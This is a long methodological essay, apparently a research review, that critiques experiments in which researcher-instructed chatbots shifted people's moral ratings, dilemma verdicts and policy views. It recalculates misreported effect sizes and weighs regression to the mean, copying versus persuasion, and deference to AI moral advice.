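The abstract reports large effects on wrongness, with a Cohen's d of 0.735 to 1.576 immediately after the conversation and 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later. A d of 2 after five minutes with a chatbot would be extraordinary. The higher range at two weeks also appears to support the statement that the effect grew stronger over time.

These numbers are almost certainly not Cohen's d. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that when the same people provide both measurements, one can calculate d from the test statistic t and the number of people n:

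d = t / √n

Teng and colleagues report t = 3.514 from 51 people for the immediate proportional change in wrongness. That t-value and sample size give a d of 0.49, but the paper reports 0.181.

The punishment figures suggest that Teng and colleagues reported the standard deviation of the individual differences where Cohen's d should be. The immediate comparison has t = 2.303 from 50 people, so d is 0.326. The mean difference is 0.099, so the standard deviation must be 0.099 / 0.326, or about 0.304. The reported "Cohen's d" is 0.305. Some statistics programs print the two values next to each other, so they would be easy to mix up.

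The punishment ratings after two weeks allow a more precise check. In the stricter direction, these had risen by 1.019 points, with a reported d of 1.947. If 1.947 were d, t would be nearly 10 and the p-value would be extremely small. If 1.947 is the standard deviation, then d is 0.52 and t is 2.67, which gives a p-value of about 0.013. Teng and colleagues compared three pairs of ratings, so their Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by three. This gives 0.039, the p-value they report.

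The effects on wrongness can be recalculated on the same basis. The larger number in each range must belong to the stricter direction, because otherwise the smaller changes in the lenient direction would not have been significant.

| Direction | Reported "d", just after | Recalculated | Reported "d", two weeks | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 1.576 | 0.79 | 2.069 | 0.72 |
| More lenient | 0.735 | 0.53 | 1.038 | 0.50 |

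These effects are still respectable, but they no longer grow. The reported numbers rose because people's changes varied more after two weeks, as one would expect. The averages did move slightly further in the chatbot's direction, by 0.23 and 0.13 scale points.

Teng and colleagues did not compare the change in wrongness with the change in punishment, but the standard deviations can also be used to estimate that comparison. In the stricter direction, wrongness had risen by 0.46 points more than punishment after two weeks. The uncertainty in this difference depends on how strongly people's changes in the two ratings were correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 1.27 points, so punishment could then have moved somewhat further than wrongness, or hardly at all. For the difference to be significant with 26 people, the correlation would need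 to be at least 0.84, which is implausibly high for changes in such noisy ratings.

The data are therefore compatible with a real dissociation between wrongness and punishment, with no difference between them, and with punishment ratings moving in the same direction as wrongness ratings but by less. The path model would predict this last pattern if the chatbot mainly changed people's view of the norm. A figure of 43–69% fits well, but with so few people, many other figures would have fitted too.

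### Why punishment might move less

A larger experiment could confirm that punishment ratings move less than wrongness ratings without explaining why. Teng and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is Malle's view that punishment is a separate response, and the other is that they had instructed the chatbot to change wrongness ratings, not punishment ratings. If the second is right, the result reflects the chatbot's instructions, and a chatbot instructed to argue about penalties might produce the opposite pattern.

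However, several of the chatbot's arguments for leniency have more to do with blame or punishment, even though it was instructed to target wrongness. Pressure on the manager bears on blame, the chance to reverse the promotion bears on the penalty, and proportionality is directly about how heavy a penalty should be. If people respond to such arguments as they respond to the corresponding facts in a story, punishment ratings should have fallen at least as far as wrongness ratings. But the immediate drop in punishment ratings averaged 0.17 points, less than half the 0.39-point drop in wrongness ratings.

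This may just be noise, since both changes are small, but some of the change in wrongness may also have been a change in blame. Teng and colleagues didn't ask about blame, so someone who came to think that the manager had little choice could express that only through the wrongness and punishment ratings, and the wrongness question came first. That question asked how immoral the event was, which people could take to be about the person as well as the act. If there had been a separate question about blame, the wrongness ratings might have changed less.

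Teng and colleagues kept recordings of all the conversations, which show what the chatbot actually said, while the prompt shows only what it was supposed to raise. They or others could use the recordings to sort the chatbot's arguments by type and check whether people who heard about pressure changed different ratings from people who heard about the harm to colleagues.

The punishment scale may also have been hard to use. People have some idea what should happen to a judge who takes a friend's case, but it is much less clear what penalty a father deserves for requiring his son to become a pilot, or what a 4 out of 9 would mean. With 8 seconds to decide, many people probably picked a number that felt about right. That would add noise to the punishment ratings, making a real effect harder to detect without making it smaller.

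On the other hand, the procedure may have reduced the difference between the wrongness and punishment ratings, because participants always rated wrongness first and punishment a second and a half later. Someone who has just moved from 3 to 5 on the first scale may make a similar change on the second to be consistent. Asking the questions separately, or asking separate groups of people as in Cushman's experiments, might therefore reveal a larger difference than Teng and colleagues found.

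### What else could have changed the wrongness ratings

The evidence that wrongness ratings changed during the conversation is better, but the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean could have produced the same change. Makin and Orban de Xivry give a similar example, in which researchers group nerve cells by their initial activity and find that the quiet ones become more active and the active ones less so, which noise alone can produce.

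Neither high nor low control ratings changed detectably in that time, while ratings of the discussed misdeeds moved in both directions. Direct comparisons with the control were significant, clearly for strictness (p = 0.008) and narrowly for leniency (p = 0.045). These tests compare the changes themselves, so they avoid the mistake Teng and colleagues made with punishment. Teng and colleagues do not report a similar split for the punishment ratings.

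What the control can't show is whether the chatbot's arguments did the work, since nobody discussed the misdeed in the control rounds. The lopsided results make this more than a formality. Strictness moved wrongness ratings about three times as far as leniency, though there was plenty of room on the scale in both directions. Suppose that thinking and talking about a misdeed for five minutes makes it seem worse, whatever the chatbot argues. Call this effect D, and call the effect of the chatbot's arguments P, assuming that it is equally strong in both directions. Then

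P + D = 1.25 and −P + D = −0.39

which gives P = 0.82 and D = 0.43. On these assumptions, about a third of the immediate rise in the stricter direction would come from discussion alone, and the arguments for leniency would have been twice as effective as they seem. It's also possible that arguments for strictness are simply more persuasive, or that people with low ratings were less sure of them. Because the first rating determined the direction, nobody heard arguments for strictness about a misdeed that they already judged harshly, or arguments for leniency about one that they judged mildly. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the starting point.

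### How much lasted two weeks

Regression to the mean could distort the follow-up ratings more, because people are more likely to remember and repeat a rating they gave five minutes ago than one from two weeks ago. Teng and colleagues again used the split control ratings, but compared ratings just after the conversation with those at the follow-up. High ratings of discussed misdeeds held steady, whereas high control ratings fell (p = 0.005), and the difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.033). Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted.

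It suggests nearly the reverse. Suppose that ratings of the discussed misdeeds fall from 7.5 to 7.1 during the conversation and stay there for two weeks, while ratings of the control misdeeds stay at 7.5 during the conversation and then fall to 7.1. Over the two weeks, the discussed misdeeds' ratings hold steady and the control misdeeds' ratings fall, just as Teng and colleagues found, but both end at 7.1. In this example, the chatbot produced in five minutes a fall that would have happened within two weeks anyway.

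The control numbers in this example are invented. Teng and colleagues report that the fall was significant but not how large it was, so some of the chatbot's effect may well have survived. But because the control ratings fell significantly more, the gap between the two sets narrowed, and the shift towards leniency got smaller after the conversation. Measuring how much was left would require comparing the changes from the first rating to the follow-up, which Teng and colleagues don't report for the split control ratings.

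In the stricter direction, low control ratings also rose a little over the two weeks, and the difference from the persuaded ratings was not significant (p = 0.120), though that comparison included only 19 people. The immediate shift was much larger in this direction, so part of it is more likely to have lasted.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's figures allow a rough estimate of how much regression to the mean to expect. The high and low wrongness ratings started 4.30 points apart (7.49 and 3.19) and were 2.30 points apart after two weeks, so the gap closed by 2.00 points. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between ratings made about a week apart. If the same correlation held over two weeks, the gap would shrink to 66% of its original size, or 2.84 points, without any chatbot. Regression could therefore account for 1.46 of the 2.00 points, or nearly three quarters of the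 convergence. This is only an indication of scale, because the correlation comes from sacrificial dilemmas. It does not apply to the immediate ratings, where the split control shows that regression was slight.

The punishment ratings have the same problem. The clearest sign that they became stricter was the 1.02-point rise at the follow-up. But Teng and colleagues had selected these misdeeds for their low wrongness ratings, and people who happen to rate a misdeed as less wrong than usual will tend to give it a low punishment rating too. Some of the rise would therefore have occurred anyway, so the evidence that punishment ratings moved isn't conclusive either.

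Nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply so far. The closest parallel is *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, which reports two preregistered experiments on moral inclination. In those experiments, the effects of talking with a chatbot were still strong after two weeks but had decayed slightly. Decay is a more familiar pattern than growth.

### Whether participants noticed

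Teng and colleagues also say that participants remained unaware of the persuasive intent. Their evidence is that in ratings after each round, participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets.

These ratings don't measure whether participants noticed an attempt to change their minds, since a person can notice one and still find the other side pleasant and convincing. It's also unclear what participants meant when they called a chatbot convincing after a conversation about cats and dogs. And the lack of a significant difference in a sample of this size doesn't establish that the two scores were the same.

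In half the rounds, participants rated a misdeed, discussed it with a chatbot that kept raising points on one side, and then rated it again. Some could have guessed the experiment's purpose and changed their second rating to please the researchers. That is less likely to explain the ratings they gave at home two weeks later, but those ratings are the most susceptible to regression to the mean.

Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* describes an earlier experiment in which people read a statement by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Their answers tended to follow the statement, but 80% said it had not influenced them. These responses don't show whether people suspected an intent to persuade them. People may notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and wrongly believe they resisted, or accept that it changed their mind without suspecting that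 anyone had told it to. Teng and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by asking participants, at the end of the session, what they thought the chatbot had been trying to do.

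## Chatbots that argue from rules or from consequences

Teng and colleagues measured only people's ratings of particular misdeeds. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can change people's deontological inclination (to reject harm on principle) and their utilitarian inclination (to favour the best overall outcome). They also conclude that the change lasts at least two weeks and carries over to views on public policy.

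Their two experiments are larger than the Hong Kong one and avoid some of its problems. They show convincingly that chatbots changed participants' verdicts on the dilemmas they discussed. But participants never judged a dilemma they hadn't discussed, so the evidence that their general moral inclination changed is much weaker.

### Measuring the two inclinations separately

Psychologists used to measure moral inclination by counting how often people accept harm in sacrificial dilemmas. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* (Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni, 2017) gives the example of townspeople hiding from soldiers who will murder them. Smothering a baby who is about to cry would keep the soldiers from finding everyone else. Counting how many people accept the smothering doesn't show whether they care a great deal about saving lives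 or just have few qualms about killing.

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, dealt with this by using *process dissociation*, a method borrowed from memory research. They gave each dilemma a second version, in which the harm achieves much less. In the second version of the baby dilemma, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour. Another pair involves torturing someone to stop either a deadly bomb or a messy paint bomb. Rules and outcomes conflict in the first version of each dilemma but agree in the second, because there the harm breaks a rule and isn't worth it either.

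The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a share U of a person's answers. Where it doesn't, an aversion to causing harm decides a share D of the remaining answers. If neither decides, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

share of harmful acts rejected when rules and outcomes agree = U + (1 − U) × D

share of harmful acts rejected when they conflict = (1 − U) × D

A person's utilitarian inclination, U, is the share of harmful acts they reject when rules and outcomes agree minus the share they reject when rules and outcomes conflict. Their deontological inclination, D, is the second share divided by 1 − U. For someone who rejects 80% of the harmful acts when rules and outcomes agree and 50% when they conflict, U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and D = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71.

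These rejection rates are realistic. In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020) gave nine of the ten standard pairs to 1,010 people, who rejected about 76% and 43% of the acts.

There is some evidence that U and D measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people an extra mental task lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) point out in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* that neither score shows that a person subscribes to a moral philosophy. Someone can score high on U without thinking they have a general duty to do as much good as possible.

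### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o and programmed one with deontological principles and the other with utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, 124 people recruited online judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person was randomly assigned to one of the chatbots. They reread each dilemma, discussed it with the chatbot, and then judged whether the harmful act was appropriate. The conversations were short, averaging about two and a half exchanges per person for each dilemma (6,106 in total). After another two weeks, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas alone.

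| Chatbot and inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based: deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based: utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based: deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based: utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The numbers average zero across both groups and all three rounds, so they are evidently standardised scores, in which 1 is one standard deviation, rather than raw values of U and D. They show that people moved a long way relative to how much people differ from one another, but not how many dilemmas they answered differently.

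Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for by more than 0.8 points, with no statistically significant change in the other. Just after the conversations, the groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and d = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were d = 0.53 and d = 0.73. These values match those calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, so they are true Cohen's d values, unlike the figures from Hong Kong.

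This experiment has two advantages over the Hong Kong one. The chatbot's side was chosen at random rather than based on the participant's first answers, so regression to the mean can't explain why the groups moved apart. Both groups also discussed the dilemmas in the same way and for a similar purpose, so the difference between them must come from what the chatbots said.

Chatbots appear to have a larger effect when two with different aims are compared with each other than when either is compared with no chatbot. The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, the rule-based chatbot raised deontological inclination by d = 0.77 and the outcome-based chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by d = 0.67. Discussion itself may account for some of this. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to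 Moral Norms* reports that people give moral norms more weight when they think about their reasons first. But the group with the outcome-based chatbot also discussed reasons, and its deontological inclination was no higher than the control group's. Discussion alone therefore can't explain the rule-based chatbot's effect, unless the utilitarian arguments cancelled out the effect of discussion in the other group.

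The second experiment also contradicts the claim that each chatbot affected only the moral inclination that matched its arguments. People who talked with the rule-based chatbot had a lower utilitarian inclination than the control group (d = −0.75), a difference about as large as the rise in their deontological inclination.

### A changed inclination or twenty changed answers?

Participants judged each dilemma right after a chatbot had argued about it. Some may have followed the chatbot's recommendation without finding its reasons convincing. Their moral inclination scores would still have changed, because the scores are calculated from these answers.

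The formulas show what this would look like. The rule-based chatbot presumably opposed the harmful act in all 20 dilemmas. The outcome-based chatbot presumably opposed it in the ten where it did little good and favoured it in the other ten. Take the person from the earlier example, and suppose that they copy the chatbot's answer in 30% of the dilemmas of each type and stick to their own answers in the rest:

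| | Rejected when rules and outcomes agree | Rejected when they conflict | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers only | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Copies the rule-based chatbot | 86% | 65% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Copies the outcome-based chatbot | 86% | 35% | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Copying the outcome-based chatbot raises U and leaves D unchanged, whatever the starting values and however often the person copies. Copying the rule-based chatbot raises D and lowers U. Lyu and colleagues found this pattern in the second experiment. The first experiment also fits it, although the fall in utilitarian inclination there was too small to be statistically significant.

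People may have copied the chatbot, or they may have found its arguments about each dilemma convincing and changed their minds. Either would produce the same pattern, and neither requires any change in how they would approach a new dilemma. The selective movement of U and D is therefore not good evidence that the chatbots changed two separate inclinations.

People who copied the outcome-based chatbot every time would have a U of 1, so calculating D would require dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five people across the two experiments for giving only utilitarian answers. If the chatbot persuaded those people to answer that way, excluding them makes its effect look slightly smaller than it was.

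Another reason for caution is that people's answers to these dilemmas are only weakly related. Kunnari and colleagues repeatedly split the dilemmas into two halves and checked how well people's scores on one half predicted their scores on the other. The estimated reliability was only 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The typical correlation between answers to two different dilemmas was 0.06. They accept that measurement errors can cancel out in group averages, so low reliability doesn't cast doubt on the differences between Lyu and colleagues' groups, but it does make it less clear what those groups differ in. If someone's verdict on the crying baby barely predicts their verdict on torture, people may not have much of a general inclination for a chatbot to change.

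Researchers could solve this by having people discuss ten of the pairs with the chatbot and then judge ten new ones. If people's general inclination has changed, their answers to the new dilemmas should change too. Researchers could also show some people only the chatbot's answer and others both its answer and its reasoning. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* takes a similar approach with 18 dilemmas.

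### What lasted two weeks

Lyu and colleagues interpret the follow-up results as a sign of "deep internalization" rather than superficial agreement. They chose a two-week interval partly so that participants would be less likely to remember their answers.

Two weeks may not be long enough for that. By the follow-up, participants had judged each dilemma twice and argued about it once. The dilemmas are also memorable. One standard dilemma asks whether to kill the young Adolf Hitler to prevent the Second World War. In the example above, the person copied the chatbot in six of the 20 dilemmas. Participants kept about three-quarters of their shift, and this person could do the same by repeating only four or five of those six answers.

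Still, participants who had talked with a chatbot kept most of their changed verdicts, even with no chatbot there to please. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that most changes in verdicts on such dilemmas don't last when they happen without persuasion. So the participants probably did change their minds about some of the dilemmas, or at least settled on an answer they were content to repeat. If they changed their minds, "internalization" is a fair word for it, but they may have internalised a separate view about each dilemma, such as whether to smother a baby or torture a bomber.

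Lyu and colleagues also describe the decay as slight. This is fair for utilitarian inclination, where the gap between the groups shrank from 0.94 to 0.77 points. But the gap in deontological inclination shrank from 0.90 to 0.52 points, or about 40% in two weeks, partly because deontological inclination drifted up in the group with the outcome-based chatbot.

They also argue that deontological shifts fade while utilitarian shifts are stable, because the decline after the conversation was significant for the rule-based chatbot (p = 0.017) but not for the outcome-based one (p = 0.116). Gelman and Stern warned against this mistake, since one result can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. The declines were 0.23 and 0.16 points, and the test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.10. The difference between the declines is therefore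 0.07 points with a standard error of about 0.14, which chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.6).

### Would people trust a chatbot on such questions?

Lyu and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting people to listen to a chatbot about killing one person to save others. People may resist because they think machines can't feel anything, and feeling seems essential to morality. But they may also be less defensive than with a human, because they don't suspect a chatbot of having an agenda. People did listen in the experiments, but the results don't show why.

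Zhang and Zhao studied what makes such a chatbot seem trustworthy, in an experiment with 447 people from a Chinese online panel. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* that participants first spent about six minutes talking with a chatbot about their own stress. The chatbot was warm and used emojis with some participants, and was formal and efficient with others. Participants then read either a life-and-death dilemma or a less serious one. The chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted harm for the greater good or refused to cause it.

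Neither warmth nor competence made much difference by itself. In the less serious dilemmas, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more. When lives were at stake, they saw the formal chatbot as more capable of moral judgment and feeling, particularly if it recommended accepting harm to save more people. Overall, they attributed slightly more moral emotion to a chatbot that accepted the harm than to one that refused. Zhang suggests they took accepting the harm as a sign of concern for the people it would save.

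This makes it less surprising that an outcome-based chatbot can persuade people, since they don't necessarily see it as cold. But Zhang and Zhao asked participants to rate the chatbot, not to judge the dilemma before and after hearing its answer, so their results don't show whether the chatbot people trusted most would also have changed their minds most.

### From dilemmas to policies

In the second experiment, participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with each of 11 policies that their local government was supposedly considering and how likely they were to vote for it. Nobody had discussed these policies with a chatbot, so these ratings come closest to testing for a general change.

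Lyu and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable. The table shows their estimates, in scale points, of how much the rule-based chatbot changed people's answers by raising their deontological inclination.

| Proposed policy | Agreement | Voting intention |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice on abortion | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| Mandatory vaccination | −0.44 | −0.45 |
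| Compulsory organ donation after death | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| Legal, regulated prostitution | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| Any method of interrogating terrorists, including torture | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Government surveillance | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| Compulsory military service | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Legal euthanasia | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Enforced quarantine | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Ban on most private gun ownership | −0.22 | −0.26 |
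| Death penalty | −0.20 | −0.30 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the one on agreement with the death penalty, though a few are only barely so. For the outcome-based chatbot, the corresponding effects through utilitarian inclination were small, inconsistent in direction and not significant. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be.

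The estimates for the rule-based chatbot are indirect, because each is the product of two numbers. The first is the chatbot's effect on deontological inclination, which was 0.63 points compared with the control group. The second is the difference in policy views associated with a one-point difference in deontological inclination, after adjusting for the chatbot and for utilitarian inclination. For abortion, the estimate is −0.52, so the second number must be about −0.83 (0.63 × −0.83 ≈ −0.52).

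Random assignment supports only the first number. The second is a correlation, and people with high and low scores also differ in other ways. For example, religious people tend to have a higher deontological inclination, as Kunnari and colleagues mention, and many of them oppose abortion for religious reasons. A chatbot that raises someone's score doesn't make them religious, so it may change their view of abortion by much less than 0.52 points.

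The product can therefore be significant even if the chatbot changed no one's policy views. A more direct test is the *total effect*, the difference in average support between people who talked with the rule-based chatbot and people in the control group. Because people were randomly assigned, that difference could be attributed to the chatbot. Lyu and colleagues base their conclusion on the indirect effects and leave the full models to a supplement. Without the total effects, it is plausible, but not established, that the chatbot lowered support for these policies.

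The standard dilemmas include one about abortion, one about torture and one about vaccination policy, although Lyu and colleagues stress that the chatbots didn't discuss politics. If Lyu and colleagues used the standard set, participants argued with a chatbot about all three topics shortly before rating policies on them. Any effect on those ratings might come directly from the discussion and not from a change in general inclination.

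The abortion dilemma is a poor measure of moral inclination. In the version where both principles were supposed to count against the abortion, 78.5% of participants in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* judged it appropriate, and the researchers dropped the dilemma from their analysis. Answers to it probably reflect people's views on abortion more than their views on rules and outcomes. This may partly explain why the abortion policy has the largest estimate in the table. However, the estimate for compulsory organ donation is nearly as large, and that policy has no counterpart among the standard dilemmas.

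#### The death penalty

The death penalty is the only one of the policies that concerns punishment. The indirect effect on voting intention was −0.30 (95% confidence interval −0.57 to −0.08), and on agreement it was −0.20 (−0.51 to 0.03). The estimates are close together and the intervals overlap almost entirely, so these results don't show that the chatbot changed how people would vote but not what they thought.

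This result also provides little evidence about punishment judgments. A person can oppose the death penalty because they think the state shouldn't kill, and still want murderers imprisoned for life. To study those judgments, researchers would have to ask what a particular offender deserves, as Teng and colleagues did, or measure punitive attitudes more broadly, as other studies of AI influence have.

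#### Opposition to harm or opposition to change

The estimates are negative for free choice on abortion, the death penalty and a ban on private guns, even though people who oppose the first don't usually also oppose both of the others. Lyu and colleagues explain this by a preference for not acting. They think people with a stronger deontological inclination worry more about breaking a moral rule themselves, and that supporting a new policy feels riskier than leaving things as they are.

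This may well be right, but it changes what the scores mean. In sacrificial dilemmas, refusing to do harm usually means doing nothing, so process dissociation can't separate respect for rules from a general reluctance to act. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes its successor, the CNI model, which measures a preference for inaction separately. The rule-based chatbot may have taught people to respect moral rules, or to treat "no" as the safe answer. Someone who has just answered "not appropriate" to most of 20 dilemmas might even carry that habit over to the next questionnaire.

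Because all 11 policies were new, these explanations predict the same answers. Asking some participants about abolishing an existing death penalty would distinguish between them. Participants should support abolition more than the control group does if the chatbot made them more opposed to killing, but less if it made them more reluctant to change things or more inclined to say no.

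## Advice on what to do in a dilemma

Lyu and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had copied the chatbot's answers or found its arguments convincing. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments designed to find out, using more ordinary dilemmas than whether to smother a baby. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns that buyers online would pay $300, and must decide whether to keep the promise.

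A person's verdict on what to do in a dilemma can change while their other judgments stay the same. Someone who decides to take the $300 may still think breaking the promise is wrong, but not wrong enough to give up $100 to avoid it. Landes and colleagues measured only the verdict, on a 100-point slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

### Deference and being convinced

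Suppose an AI system recommends selling the laptop online, and the owner changes their mind. If the system pointed out that the uncle could easily find a similar laptop for $200, and the owner agrees that this matters, then the owner has been convinced by a reason that would be just as good coming from someone they distrusted. If the owner instead takes the recommendation itself as a sign that selling online is right, they are deferring to the system. The two can also mix, as when someone is persuaded partly by a friend's reasons and partly by the friend's good judgment.

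Many philosophers object to deference in ethics, though not in physics, where few people can check the facts for themselves. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that eating meat is immoral only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Even if the belief is correct, this person can't explain it or work out what it implies about wearing leather shoes. Some ethicists, however, care mainly about whether people act well, and they would welcome deference to an advisor with better moral judgment than the user.

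Deference normally depends on how much people trust the advisor, while being convinced depends on the reasons given. Researchers can therefore change only the advisor or only the reasons and see which makes a difference.

### Changing the advisor

The first well-known experiment of this kind used the trolley problem. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They then showed each American participant one of these answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". Participants judged either the switch dilemma, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, or the bridge dilemma, in which someone can stop the trolley only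 by pushing a stranger in front of it.

In the bridge dilemma, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger if ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, and 25% if it had argued against it. For the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. Participants were more likely to think the advice had swayed other people than themselves.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people, but these figures cover only the 767 (41%) who could correctly identify both the advisor and the advice afterwards. They had announced this exclusion rule in advance, and it makes sense for studying how people respond to advice they have taken in. But it probably makes the effect look larger than it was among everyone who saw the advice. If the excluded 59% had ignored the advice completely, the 38-point gap for ChatGPT would have been about 16 points in the full sample. The rule could also bias the comparison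 if people remember advice better when they agree with it.

Landes and colleagues made a similar comparison in their first experiment, in which 189 people in the UK judged six everyday dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the conditions credited it to ChatGPT and half to "Frederick Shields", an invented philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave verdicts about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, and the advisor's name did not significantly change this gap. However, participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy.

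This experiment alone can't show that the two names were equally persuasive. The effect of the advice differed between them by about 2 points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, almost as large as the effect of the advice itself. In the earlier bridge dilemma, the moral advisor had somewhat more influence than ChatGPT, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Better evidence comes from *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors in four studies, the first with 1,168 participants.

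In their second experiment, Landes and colleagues gave the advisor a track record. The 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about selling a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", supposedly an experimental system, by asking it about other problems. It gave half of them useful answers and the other half useless ones, such as dealing with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Finally, everyone read sensible advice on the original dilemma and judged it again. The table shows how far the average verdict moved, with positive numbers meaning it became more altruistic.

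| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6 | −18 |
| Useless | +11 | −18 |

People were randomly assigned the advice they read, so the gap between the columns must come from the advice. The gap was 29 points after useless answers and 24 points after useful ones, so a useless record did not narrow it. Given the margin of error, the bad record probably did not reduce the advice's influence by more than about 5 points. This is much firmer evidence than the comparison of names in the first experiment.

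Landes and colleagues also report an average change of 18.5 points, but that figure counts movement in any direction, including away from the advice. It therefore includes the ordinary instability that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found when nobody gave advice. The average movement towards the advice was about 13 points. Even this smaller figure is no guide to everyday dilemmas in general. In the first experiment, advice labelled as AI had clearly worked on only three of the six dilemmas, and Landes and colleagues chose the laptop and car dilemmas for the second experiment because it had worked well on them.

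People's opinion of the useless AdviceAI also improved quickly. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated its quality at −33 after its first two answers but at about 1 after the sensible advice on the dilemma. They evidently gave a lot of weight to the latest answer. The experiment doesn't show whether they did so because they found the answer's reasons good or because the AI no longer looked broken.

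### Changing the reasons

The third experiment addressed this. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group read the same reasons as before, such as that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. A second group read the bare recommendation, padded to a similar length with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons about sentient laptops, alien observers and fortune-telling squirrels.

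The recommendation alone made verdicts 6.9 points more selfish. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points for the group that read good reasons, which was not significantly different from the effect of the recommendation alone. Absurd reasons for taking the money backfired, making verdicts 6.9 points more altruistic. Sensible advice to keep the promise had produced a shift of about the same size in the second experiment, when AdviceAI's record was good.

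Landes and colleagues had not predicted the backfire and advise caution about it. They also had no group that judged the dilemma twice without advice. If people become more altruistic when they think about the promise a second time, that tendency, rather than the squirrels, explains part of the 6.9 points, and the bare recommendation had more influence than it appears to.

The result doesn't rule out that good reasons add to the effect of a recommendation. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives an extra effect of about 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 7. At the top of that range, a recommendation with good reasons would have twice the effect of one without reasons.

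*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), later published as *Justification optional*, fills some of this gap with a larger experiment on the bridge dilemma. The researchers took two of ChatGPT's original answers and deleted the argument from some copies, leaving only the recommendation. They analysed responses from 1,269 people who had again correctly identified the advisor and the advice. The table shows how many approved of pushing the stranger.

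| Advisor and form of advice | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

The gap between people given opposite advice by ChatGPT was 43 points when the advice came with an argument and 54 points when it didn't. Chance could explain the difference, but with groups of this size, the argument is unlikely to have added more than two or three points to ChatGPT's influence.

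People rated advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. Among those who followed advice with an argument, people who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than people who thought the same advice came from a moral advisor (4.3 against 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people wanted relief from a painful choice, took whatever advice was available, and looked for a justification afterwards. In their view, people used ChatGPT's argument as the justification because they didn't see ChatGPT as a moral authority. A simpler explanation is that people expected less of a chatbot, so the same argument impressed them more.

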